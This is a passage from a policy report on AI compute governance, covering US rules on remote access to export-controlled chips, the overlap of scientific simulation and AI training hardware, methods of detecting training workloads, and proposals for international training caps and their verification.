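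BIS now maintains that the 2023 restriction on chips "for an entity" in China always covered some rentals. On this reading, an exporter already needed a licence if a Chinese company was the buyer behind the transaction or used more than half of a data centre's computing power remotely. BIS advises companies that violated this requirement to report themselves.

This older test does not depend on size. A small data centre that rents 60 of its 100 H100s to one Chinese company meets it with less than a million TPP. A data centre that rents the same company 700 of its 10,000 H100s meets neither the older test nor the new one. To stay within the law, an operator would have to check both the customer's share and total.

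The words "for an entity" can be read as BIS reads them, particularly when an operator buys chips to fulfil a contract with a single Chinese customer. But BIS's conduct after 2023 suggests that it understood them differently at the time. Its May 2025 policy statement treated training for Chinese companies as a warning sign of military use, an odd way to describe something already forbidden. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier data centres "contestable". Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the previous rules "arguably" did not prevent remote access.

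Operators who report an old contract may be admitting to a violation that a court would not have recognised. If they apply for a licence to continue the contract, they give BIS much of the same information. Katten advises companies to consult a lawyer before they report anything.

### Can foreign operators be checked?

An operator knows how many chips each customer rents, but not necessarily who is behind the customer. A Chinese developer could rent through a new company in a third country, or through a reseller that combines orders from many clients. Ownership records are hard to obtain in some countries, and they need not include contracts to train models for someone else. The supplier knows even less than the operator, because it relies on what the operator chooses to disclose.

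BIS's main leverage is the operator's need for more chips. A fast-growing data centre has good reason to cooperate because its next order depends on satisfying the supplier. An operator that has enough chips could quietly accept a restricted customer and collect rent for several years before it wants to buy again. BIS has therefore also threatened countries that tolerate evasion. They may face import restrictions or stricter export rules, and BIS may add companies there to its list of restricted businesses.

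A rental of this size draws too little power to stand out in a large data centre, so physical signs would reveal little. Governments could instead compare operators' records with customs data. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister announced shortly before the rule that data centres in the country would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. Governments could use those figures to detect missing chips, but not to identify the customers using the rest.

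Missing chips are a concern in the region. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. Controls on rentals could increase smuggling, since a Chinese company that can no longer rent H100s legally has more reason to buy them illegally.

### Effects in Southeast Asia and reactions to the rule

Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand face both parts of the rule. They may lose their Chinese customers, and they need a licence for new chips even if they serve only local banks and universities. A US cloud company building a data centre in the same country can import the same chips without a licence. The exemption may therefore move business to American companies, even though BIS presents it as a measure against smuggling.

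The controls could also affect lenders, because a data centre that expected to repay its loans from one large Chinese contract now depends on a licensing decision in Washington. Katten advises lenders to examine borrowers' customers and to treat export violations as a possible ground for default. Operators in Europe can still buy chips for ordinary customers, but they must make the same checks.

Supporters of the rule can argue, essentially as BIS does, that restricting chip sales makes little sense if the buyer can rent the same chips a few hundred kilometres away. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. The Remote Access Security Act has support in both parties, which suggests that many in Congress share the rule's aim, whatever they think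 of BIS's authority to pursue it without Congress.

The rule partly addresses the chip industry's complaints about the AI Diffusion Rule, because it drops the national quotas and no longer requires a licence for every country. But suppliers must now also investigate their customers' customers. Morrison Foerster identifies the 12 million TPP threshold and the counting of linked sites as the main issues for companies to raise. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment, four weeks before data centres with existing Chinese customers must have their licences.

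## Simulation and training on the same hardware

Physical simulation and AI training use many of the same chips, so a limit on hardware affects both. A Chinese engineering firm that rents 1,000 H100s in Singapore to simulate the airflow around a train crosses the 12 million TPP threshold, as a language model developer would, and the exemption for recommender systems does not cover the simulation. A government that wants to spare research needs either chips that suit only one kind of work or a way to find out what a machine is computing.

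### What each kind of work needs

A weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of cells and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity of each. It advances in short time steps, calculating each cell's new values from its old ones and those of its neighbours. Engineers simulate how air flows around an aircraft or blood flows through an artery in much the same way. US weapons laboratories have relied on simulation since the country stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992. They calculate how explosives compress the metal in a warhead and how radiation and neutrons spread through it, then compare the results with data from old tests and laboratory experiments.

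| | Physical simulation | Training a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Mostly 64-bit, sometimes 32-bit | 16-bit or 8-bit |
| Operations per byte moved from memory | About 0.5 for a simple grid | Thousands for large matrices |
| Data exchange | Small, very frequent messages, mostly between neighbours | Large sums across many chips, plus heavy traffic within servers |
| Length of a run | Hours for a forecast, weeks or months for climate | Two to four months at the frontier |

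Simulations need precise numbers because each step starts from the result of the one before, so small rounding errors can grow until the result is useless. Training tolerates less precise numbers because each update is an estimate based on a sample of text. Some simulations work with fewer than 64 bits. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produces its daily forecasts in 32-bit arithmetic, according to NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS*. But when NVIDIA tried the less precise TF32 format on weather data, the wind speeds contained large errors.

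Simulation and training also differ in how much arithmetic they do for each byte moved to or from memory. Updating a simple grid takes half an operation per byte. An H100's memory delivers only 3,350 gigabytes per second, so the chip can do this work at about 1.7 trillion FLOP/s, or 5% of what its ordinary 64-bit units could do. Multiplying two 16-bit matrices with 8,192 rows and columns takes about 2,700 operations per byte, nine times what the chip needs to keep its AI units busy. Faster arithmetic therefore speeds up training but does little for many simulations.

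Network traffic follows a similar pattern. Suppose each H100 holds a cube of 512 × 512 × 512 cells, with one 64-bit number per cell. The chip can read and rewrite the cube in about 0.6 milliseconds, then must send the outer layers, about 13 megabytes, to its neighbours. In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model, each chip sends 20 gigabytes of gradients about every 7 seconds. Short network delays therefore matter more for the simulation than for training. Some weather and fluid models also use Fourier transforms, which describe a field as a sum of waves and require every chip to exchange data with every other.

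Simulation and training differ, but both need thousands of accelerators in one place, high-bandwidth memory, fast links, and software that saves the state of a run in case a chip fails. A machine built for one can usually do the other, though perhaps slowly.

### How chip design is separating them

Nvidia has been giving up 64-bit speed in favour of low-precision arithmetic. The latest figures come from *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026) by Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science.

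| Nvidia chip | Native 64-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | 8-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 67 | 1,979 | 30 |
| B200 | 40 | 4,500 | 110 |
| B300 | 1.3 | 5,000 | 3,800 |
| Rubin | 33 | 17,500 | 530 |

The B300 does 64-bit arithmetic so slowly that arithmetic limits its speed even on tasks normally limited by memory speed. Its memory delivers 8,000 gigabytes per second, enough to update a simple grid at 4 trillion FLOP/s, but its 64-bit units can reach only 1.3 trillion. The B300 is slower than the H100 on this task, although its memory is more than twice as fast.

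AMD has kept much more 64-bit hardware. Its MI300X reaches 163 trillion FLOP/s, and AMD (2026) projects more than 200 trillion for the MI430X, the chip planned for Oak Ridge's Discovery supercomputer. The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* estimates that 64-bit matrix arithmetic cost $291 per trillion FLOP/s on an H100 in 2025, $875 on a B200 and $138 on an MI300X. A simulation centre that buys Nvidia's newer B200 instead of the H100 may therefore pay three times as much for the same 64-bit speed.

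If this trend continued, simulation and training might eventually need different chips, and a government could control one kind of chip without the other. But software that performs 64-bit arithmetic on AI hardware makes such a split less likely.

### The Ozaki scheme

The Ozaki scheme multiplies matrices of 64-bit numbers using units that handle only shorter numbers. It works like multiplication on paper. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678, a person can split the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. The four small products are 672, 936, 1,904 and 2,652. Moving each to its proper decimal place and adding gives 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652, the exact answer.

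With 8-bit integer units, the software performs four steps:

1. It finds the largest number in each row of the first matrix and each column of the second, and scales the other numbers in that row or column to the same exponent. All entries become whole numbers.
2. It cuts each whole number into 8-bit slices. By the formula for Nvidia's benchmark software that a user quotes in *Nvidia and fp64?*, the default 53 bits and a sign bit fill 54/8 slices, rounded up to 7.
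3. The AI units multiply slices of the first matrix by slices of the second. Seven slices on each side make 49 pairs, but the software can skip those that affect only the digits beyond 64-bit accuracy, which leaves 28.
4. It shifts each product to its proper place and adds them all at high precision.

The third step involves no rounding. The product of two 8-bit integers is at most 2^14, so a 32-bit counter can add up about 131,000 of them before it overflows, and the software can break longer sums into parts.

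The amount of computation emulation requires depends on the data. If a row contains both a million and a millionth, they differ by a factor of 10^12, or about 2^40. Keeping every digit of the smaller number takes 40 more bits, which raises the number of slices from 7 to 12 and the number of products from 28 to 78. Nvidia's software checks the matrices, sets the number of bits, and switches to the native 64-bit units, which are very slow on a B300, if emulation would not help.

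A newer version, Ozaki II, uses remainders instead of slices. To multiply 7 by 8, the software could work with the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7, which are 1, 2 and 0 for the first number and 2, 3 and 1 for the second. Multiplying each pair and taking the remainder again gives 2, 1 and 0. The only whole number below 105, the product of the three divisors, with those remainders is 56. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders identify a single number if the divisors share no factors and their product is larger than the answer.

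Ozaki II replaces one 64-bit matrix multiplication with 3r + 1 multiplications in FP8, where r is the number of divisors. Matsuoka's figures imply 12 divisors, and therefore 37 multiplications. Dividing the B300's 5,000 trillion FP8 FLOP/s by 37 gives a ceiling of about 135 trillion 64-bit FLOP/s, a hundred times the chip's native 64-bit speed.

### How far emulation goes

Nvidia reported most of the published gains. In its tests on ecTrans, the part of a European weather model that performs wave transforms, emulated 32-bit arithmetic made the matrix products 2.4 times as fast, with errors no larger than those of native 32-bit arithmetic. Quantum Espresso, a program for calculating the properties of materials, ran 1.5 times as fast from start to finish with automatic settings. With 39 bits it ran almost three times as fast, and its results still agreed to 12 significant digits. The Quantum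 Espresso test used a graphics card with little native 64-bit hardware, so the gain would be smaller on an H100.

Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation*, a project description, cites speedups of up to 13.2 times for matrix multiplication alone. The project aims to measure when emulation is safe and when the data make it require too much computation. A whole program gains much less. One that spends a third of its time on matrix multiplication would take only about 30% less time if that part ran 13.2 times as fast.

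Matsuoka makes a much broader claim. His paper first appeared in June 2026 under a title that suggests 8-bit hardware is enough for science. In the September 2026 version, he argues more narrowly that FP8 units could do most of the multiplication in simulations dominated by matrix work, at 64-bit accuracy and under stated conditions. Other units would still have to convert numbers, add up long sums and handle unsuitable data. He calculated most of the speeds from a model of the chips and leaves the measurements to a later paper.

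Nvidia engineers who reviewed an early version of the model pointed out that it left out the work of converting the inputs. For the 8,192-row matrices above, the chip uses each number in 8,192 multiplications, so converting it once adds little work. In a sparse problem, where most matrix entries are zero, the chip may use each number only once. Matsuoka now concludes that, with existing conversion software, the native units are still the better choice for multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector. He estimates that a B300 using converted inputs would also fall short on large three-dimensional Fourier transforms, taking five to seven times the minimum time set by its memory speed, though it would still be faster than with its native 64-bit units.

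TechBriefly reports similar objections from Nicholas Malaya, an AMD fellow, who considers emulation good on benchmarks but unproven in real simulations. He says accuracy breaks down on problems where small changes in the input cause large changes in the result, as in combustion and materials science. He adds that Nvidia's method does not follow every rule of standard 64-bit arithmetic, such as the treatment of infinities. Using more slices would improve accuracy but could cancel the gain in speed.

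Malaya adds that emulation takes about twice the memory. That is plausible for the slicing method, since seven 8-bit slices add 7 bytes to the original number's 8. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, points out that many simulations are already short of memory. Dan Ernst of Nvidia replies that only the matrices in the current operation need the extra memory, usually a few gigabytes. He also says that the missing rules rarely matter in matrix multiplication, and that Nvidia has added checks for infinities and invalid numbers.

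The two companies disagree most about how many programs benefit. Malaya estimates that emulation offers little to 60–70% of scientific workloads, because they rely on operations other than dense matrix multiplication. Each company favours the method that suits its own chips, but Matsuoka, who is optimistic about emulation, also finds that sparse problems benefit least. Researchers may be able to rewrite some of these programs to use matrix multiplication. For example, Lockwood describes an Nvidia method that replaces the Fourier transforms in a fluid simulation with emulated matrix multiplication.

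Scientists disagree about whether the shift to low-precision hardware helps them. Matsuoka calls it an opportunity, because AI customers are paying for hardware that science can also use. Stefano, in *The AI era is pulling FP64 hardware away from scientific HPC*, doubts the accuracy of emulation and worries about the effort it would demand from small teams of Fortran programmers. His forum post is one person's opinion, but a university group of three would find it far harder to rewrite its software than a weather centre would. The US Department of Energy, which also funds the weapons laboratories, is planning for both emulation and native 64-bit hardware. Matsuoka reports that its Genesis Mission names Ozaki emulation as a fallback, while the Discovery supercomputer will have native 64-bit hardware. The AMD chips in El Capitan, which is used for weapons work, also have strong 64-bit units.

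### What this does to the thresholds

Emulation weakens any limit based on 64-bit speed. On adjusted peak performance, the older export score, a B300 rates about 0.4 weighted teraflops and an H100 about 20, although the B300 may be faster at emulated matrix multiplication. The supercomputer definition in US export law has a similar problem. Reaching its 64-bit limit takes about 80,000 B300s using their native units, but only about 740 at Matsuoka's ceiling for emulated speed. The definition also has a 32-bit limit, which about 2,700 B300s reach, and this narrows the gap.

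BIS could close the rest of the gap by counting emulated speed. Nvidia's Ernst partly supports this by insisting that the emulated result is "still FP64". But emulated speed depends on the software and the data, so a new library could make a legal cluster count as a supercomputer. Exporters also could not look up the emulated speed on a data sheet.

A limit on AI performance covers the B300, but it also covers chips designed for scientific computing. A chip that did only 64-bit arithmetic would reach the main TPP threshold of 4,800 at 75 trillion FLOP/s. The MI430X would have a TPP of 12,800 from its projected 64-bit speed alone. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur needs a US licence to get a few H100s for studying how drugs bind to proteins, just as an AI company there would.

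Thresholds on training runs burden simulation much less than hardware limits do. At the 22 petaflop/s that LineShine scored on the memory-heavy HPCG benchmark, a simulation would perform about 1.9 × 10^23 operations in 100 days. Even if a law counted those operations, they would reach only 2% of the European threshold. Hardware limits depend on the machine's peak speed, which is more than a hundred times as high as its HPCG score.

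### Recognising the work from outside

An exemption for science is useful only if someone can check that an exempt machine is not training AI models. Several teams have tried to identify workloads without reading the program or its data.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, to detect training. They took these readings once per second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. The runs included 867 of training, 352 of inference (the use of a finished model) and 65 of scientific programs such as Fourier transforms and simulations of bodies attracting one another. Their classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It correctly identified 98.9% of training and mislabelled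 3.06% of other work as training.

Even an error rate this low would cause trouble at a research centre. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs are training runs and the same rates apply to whole jobs. The classifier would flag about 10 training runs and 30 other jobs, so about three out of four flagged jobs would not be training runs.

Accuracy also fell on hardware and workloads that were not in the training data. A classifier trained on one model of data-centre GPU was more than 90% accurate on others, but classifiers trained on consumer GPUs were often less than 50% accurate. Accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the hardest kinds of disguised training missing from the classifier's training examples. The method also requires trustworthy readings, but a machine's owner controls the software that reports them.

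In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by clamping a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training stood out mainly because the chip draws less power while it updates the parameters. When the researchers tried to disguise training, a classifier trained on other disguises still detected three of the four methods at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth in only 48–88% of recordings until they added a rule to detect the parameter update itself.

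These results are weak evidence about real simulations, because the non-AI workloads were short, repeated operations such as sorting, copying memory or multiplying matrices. A climate program combines many such operations in changing proportions, and both teams' classifiers could misclassify an unfamiliar mixture.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a check that needs no examples of forbidden work. The inspector records the current that a GPU draws during permitted work, and a monitor raises an alarm when the current looks different. On one H200 running a small model, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. But while the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work, the monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time.

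For a research centre, this means recording every program before anyone can use it. Recording a few minutes of one run was not enough, because the monitor then flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. A centre whose scientists change their programs every week would constantly set off alarms. The recording also needs supervision, because if the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training.

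A meter on the whole building would be easier to install than a sensor on each GPU. A large training run alternates about once a second between heavy computation and data exchange, and the building's power use rises and falls with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for detecting this pattern in simulated power data. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five-minute windows, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That would still mean about three false alarms a day, so the paper also presents a test that combines evidence from many windows.

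Other programs can produce the same rhythm as training. Kimpson and colleagues generated five other loads with a similar cycle, including a loop of non-AI calculations, and each of their classifiers labelled at least 97% of the recordings as training. A faster meter would not remove the ambiguity, because no power-based detector can distinguish two programs with the same power pattern. Many simulations also alternate between computing and exchanging data, so one with steps of about a second could be mistaken for training.

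Network records might distinguish simulation from training better, since a grid simulation mostly exchanges data between chips handling neighbouring parts of the grid, while training repeatedly adds up gradients across many chips. There is less evidence for this approach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates classifying work by the traffic within a server as moderately feasible, but notes that training and inference may look alike. It rates the number of chips in a job as a poor indicator, because a determined operator could split a large job into small ones.

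### Models trained on simulation output

Research that combines simulation and training would be hard to classify even with a perfect classifier. NVIDIA's *Double-Precision Tensor Cores Speed High-Performance Computing* describes a common arrangement in which a simulation produces data, researchers train a model on it, and the model then selects cases for another detailed simulation. A single project may therefore switch between simulation, training and inference several times a day. AMD expects many future models to learn from simulations of climate, materials and nuclear engineering.

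Researchers often train such models to replace a slow simulation with a fast approximation. A law that exempted only simulation would penalise a climate scientist for switching to the faster method. If it exempted any project that included simulation, an AI developer could get a large training run exempted by adding a small simulation to the project. A regulator could instead exempt training below a certain number of operations within approved projects, but would then have to measure training separately from simulation.

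Models built for scientific purposes can also be harmful, which is why Executive Order 14110 set a much lower threshold for biological models. An exemption for medical research could therefore cover some of the models that worry governments most.

### Four ways to spare research

The simplest approach is to exempt certain users, such as universities, hospitals and national laboratories, because an exporter only has to check a list. But a listed institution could endanger the public by training a dangerous model or lending its machine to someone who does. If the list is too short, new institutes and researchers in countries that the government distrusts lose access, whatever they study.

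Weapons laboratories have the most to gain from such a list, because they cannot let outside inspectors examine classified programs and may not accept even a power sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the design of neural networks from physical signals, which suggests that measurements could also reveal something about a secret simulation. A list also lets a government deny the exemption to a rival's weapons laboratory. An exemption for all simulation would cover that laboratory, even though early export limits on computers were partly meant to stop such work.

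Exempting uses is fairer to civilian scientists, because a small university would get the same treatment as a famous one. But it depends on the checks described above, and power measurements can't show whether a simulation is of a warhead or a car engine. A false alarm takes up the researcher's time and may compromise the privacy of unpublished work, while a missed training run puts the public at risk. Rahman and Tajdari note that a regulator can adjust the classifier to miss fewer training runs by accepting more false alarms. The setting therefore determines how much of the burden falls on researchers.

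Under a size limit, users do not have to explain what they are computing if they stay below a certain amount of hardware. This suits most civilian groups, which need tens or hundreds of chips, but burdens the few that need thousands, such as centres that model the climate in fine detail. A limit also misses small but dangerous projects. At 40% utilisation, 64 H100s could reach the biological threshold of 10^23 operations in about 46 days, and such a cluster is far below the 12 million TPP allowed for rentals.

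Under supervised access, an operator keeps the hardware and reviews each project, as public supercomputing centres already do. Classification is more reliable because users do not control the system that reports the chips' activity. The operator can also compare the readings with the approved proposal and ask the researcher about a discrepancy before stopping a job. This makes mistakes easier to correct than after a sale, when the chips are in another country. But researchers have to wait for approval and reveal their plans to the operator, and the operator has to pay for the supervision. Weapons laboratories would not accept these conditions on a machine run by outsiders, but they have their own machines.

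A government could combine the last two approaches, leaving small clusters alone and offering supervised time on shared supercomputers to projects that need more. Few civilian scientists would then have to prove what they were computing on their own machines. Those with large projects would depend on the countries that own the supercomputers, and researchers refused access would have nowhere else to run their work.

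## International limits on training and how they could be checked

Some proposals go further than the laws described so far and would restrict training itself, either by capping training runs worldwide or by allowing large clusters to operate only under inspection. Governments that distrust one another are unlikely to accept such limits unless they can check that others comply, so the proposals deal largely with verification.

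### A cap of 10^24 FLOP

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation, argue that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains their draft of a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and smaller ones would not.

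| Limit | FLOP | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval required | 10^22 | 3 | 7.3 days |
| Ban on further training of existing models | 10^23 | 29 | 73 days |
| Ban on training | 10^24 | 290 | 2 years |

The third column assumes 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. The last column follows Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50%. Under the third column's more cautious assumptions, 16 H100s would take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

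Many existing models were trained with more compute than the cap allows. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025. Anyone can download some of these, so the draft limits only their further development, not their use. 10^23 FLOP would be enough to train Llama 3.1 405B on another 41 billion tokens, by the 6ND rule.

The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a facility declared to an international technical body. That threshold is about one forty-seventh of the computing power that triggers the US rule on rented chips. The same requirement would apply to clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, a limit that five of the accelerators in Oak Ridge's Lux would exceed. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in one place,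 worked together, or had links between servers faster than 25 gigabits per second.

Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of every chip. They would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer 14 days in advance. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. For a training run that needed approval, the developer would hand over its code and data for review, and inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to agree to the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list.

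Better algorithms would undermine these limits, as they do the existing thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years, the cluster limit would have to fall below one H100 to give the same protection. The draft therefore also bans research on more efficient general-purpose training. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the cap effective. They expect interviews and whistleblowers to help enforce the ban, because perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Research would still be much harder to detect than a data centre.

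### Agencies modelled on nuclear inspection

Other proposals borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) starts from the existing 10^26 FLOP threshold, which about 29,000 H100s could reach in 100 days. Governments would first require notice of larger training runs, then risk assessments, and eventually perhaps approval in advance, as some do for rocket launches.

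An International AI Agency would check these national systems. A separate agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would give countries a reason to accept inspection by allowing only those with certified systems to import the most advanced chips. Belfield argues that the chip industry suits this approach because many steps in production depend on only one to three companies, whereas sensitive nuclear goods have 6 to 59 manufacturers each.

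Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it still covers only a few frontier systems. He thinks a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is possible by 2030, which would take about 59 million H100s for 100 days at 40% utilisation. His system would control who trains at the frontier and under what conditions, while the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would stop the frontier from advancing.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) also proposes an international agency, but with legal limits on the computation used to train and run models. The hardware would report its computation directly to the agency, which could lower the limits as algorithms improved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a related proposal by Ramiah and colleagues, the "Global Compute Pause Button", in which chips would stop automatically after a set number of operations.

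### The 2026 calls to slow down

In September 2026, the head of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

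Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside each company with the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where competition law stands in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, which he thinks is much harder, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) added principles for legislation.

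Neither newspaper's account of the three steps includes a limit in FLOP or chips, but a limit on pace could be set that way. If governments allowed the largest run to double each year, it would grow from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP to 2 × 10^27 after two years. A run of that size would take 585,000 H100s for 100 days, compared with 3.7 million if the largest run kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently. Evaluators embedded in a company could confirm that it kept to such a limit, but they could not find a cluster that belonged to someone else.

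Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei and also promised to admit evaluators. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei also supports limits on chip exports to China, which makes it harder to present his plan to China as a neutral safety measure.

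### What an inspector would have to establish

To enforce a cap, inspectors would have to know where the chips are, whether anyone operates an undeclared cluster, and what the declared clusters have computed. The lower the cap, the more precise this information must be. The largest known AI data centres together contain the equivalent of 15.8 million H100 chips. If a register missed 0.1% of these, the missing 15,800 chips would need about half a year for a single run of 10^26 FLOP but could complete 54 runs of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days.

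Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, partly from power use and satellite images. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Yet 1,000 H100s could reach the 10^24 cap in 29 days, and 100 could do so in under ten months. Inspectors would therefore depend heavily on sales records, informants and the tools described below. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* has rated the readiness of these tools.

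| Tool | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who received each chip | Whether the chip is still there | Near-term |
| Location check by signal delay | That a chip is near a trusted server | Who uses the chip, and for what | Near-term in software |
| Signed usage record | How much arithmetic a chip has done | Whether the arithmetic was training | Needs research and development |
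| Stored training snapshots | That a declared run produced a particular model | Whether other runs took place | Needs research and development |
| Limits on links between groups of chips | Nothing, but they slow down large runs | What the chips compute | Speculative on the chip, near-term in outside equipment |
| Site inspection | Which chips are in a building that day | What is elsewhere, and what ran earlier | Available now |

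### Finding and counting chips

A registry would give each chip a unique number at the factory and record every sale, move and repair until someone certified its destruction. Under the draft treaty, broken chips would count as working ones until then, since an owner could otherwise report working chips as scrap and keep using them. New chips are the easiest to register because a few companies dominate production. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. China's domestic production would need separate inspectors.

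Resellers have traded older chips for years. Investigators could reconstruct many of these sales from company accounts and customs data, but even a complete sales history wouldn't show that a chip is where its owner claims.

A location check tests a claim about where a chip is by timing a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it with a digital signature that only its secret key can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip holding the key is at most 300 kilometres away. The round trip to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

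A quick response is good evidence that a chip is nearby, because network delays can only make it seem farther away. A slow response may mean only that the connection was busy. The method also cannot distinguish between places close together on opposite sides of a border, and it fails if someone extracts the secret key. A chip without an internet connection cannot respond at all. Someone would have to visit to find out whether a chip that gives no response was smuggled, is in a broken server or is in a secure laboratory.

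Checking a chip's location needs little new equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a software version would cost less than $1 million over several years and need several dozen trusted servers. The H100 already has protected circuits that could sign the chip's replies to those servers.

### The US bills on chip location

The Chip Security Act would direct the US government to require a way of detecting diverted chips. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

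The House committee's text of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to impose a location verification requirement on exported chips. The definition quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, also accepts periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site and lets the department choose the method. This is looser than the mandatory location verification described in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. According to ZDNet Korea, the bill does not force companies to install tracking technology or a remote off-switch. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that an owner could move chips before an inspection held at regular intervals.

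The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia has since announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors' locations for US government audits.

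In early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill with few changes. Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access by Chinese AI companies.

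Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information. The Senate has passed it, but it still needs House approval, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Whistleblowers could expose smuggled chips that never respond to a location check.

### Checking what declared chips have computed

For a usage record, each chip would count its operations and sign the total, and the inspector would add up the totals from all chips. The H100 already has counters for operations and data traffic, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and the operator can access them through the chip's software.

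Engineers have proposed two sturdier designs. One would scatter thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100. The other would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof case, where it would monitor everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. The first design has no protective case, and breaking into a single case might defeat the second. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no working prototype of on-chip metering.

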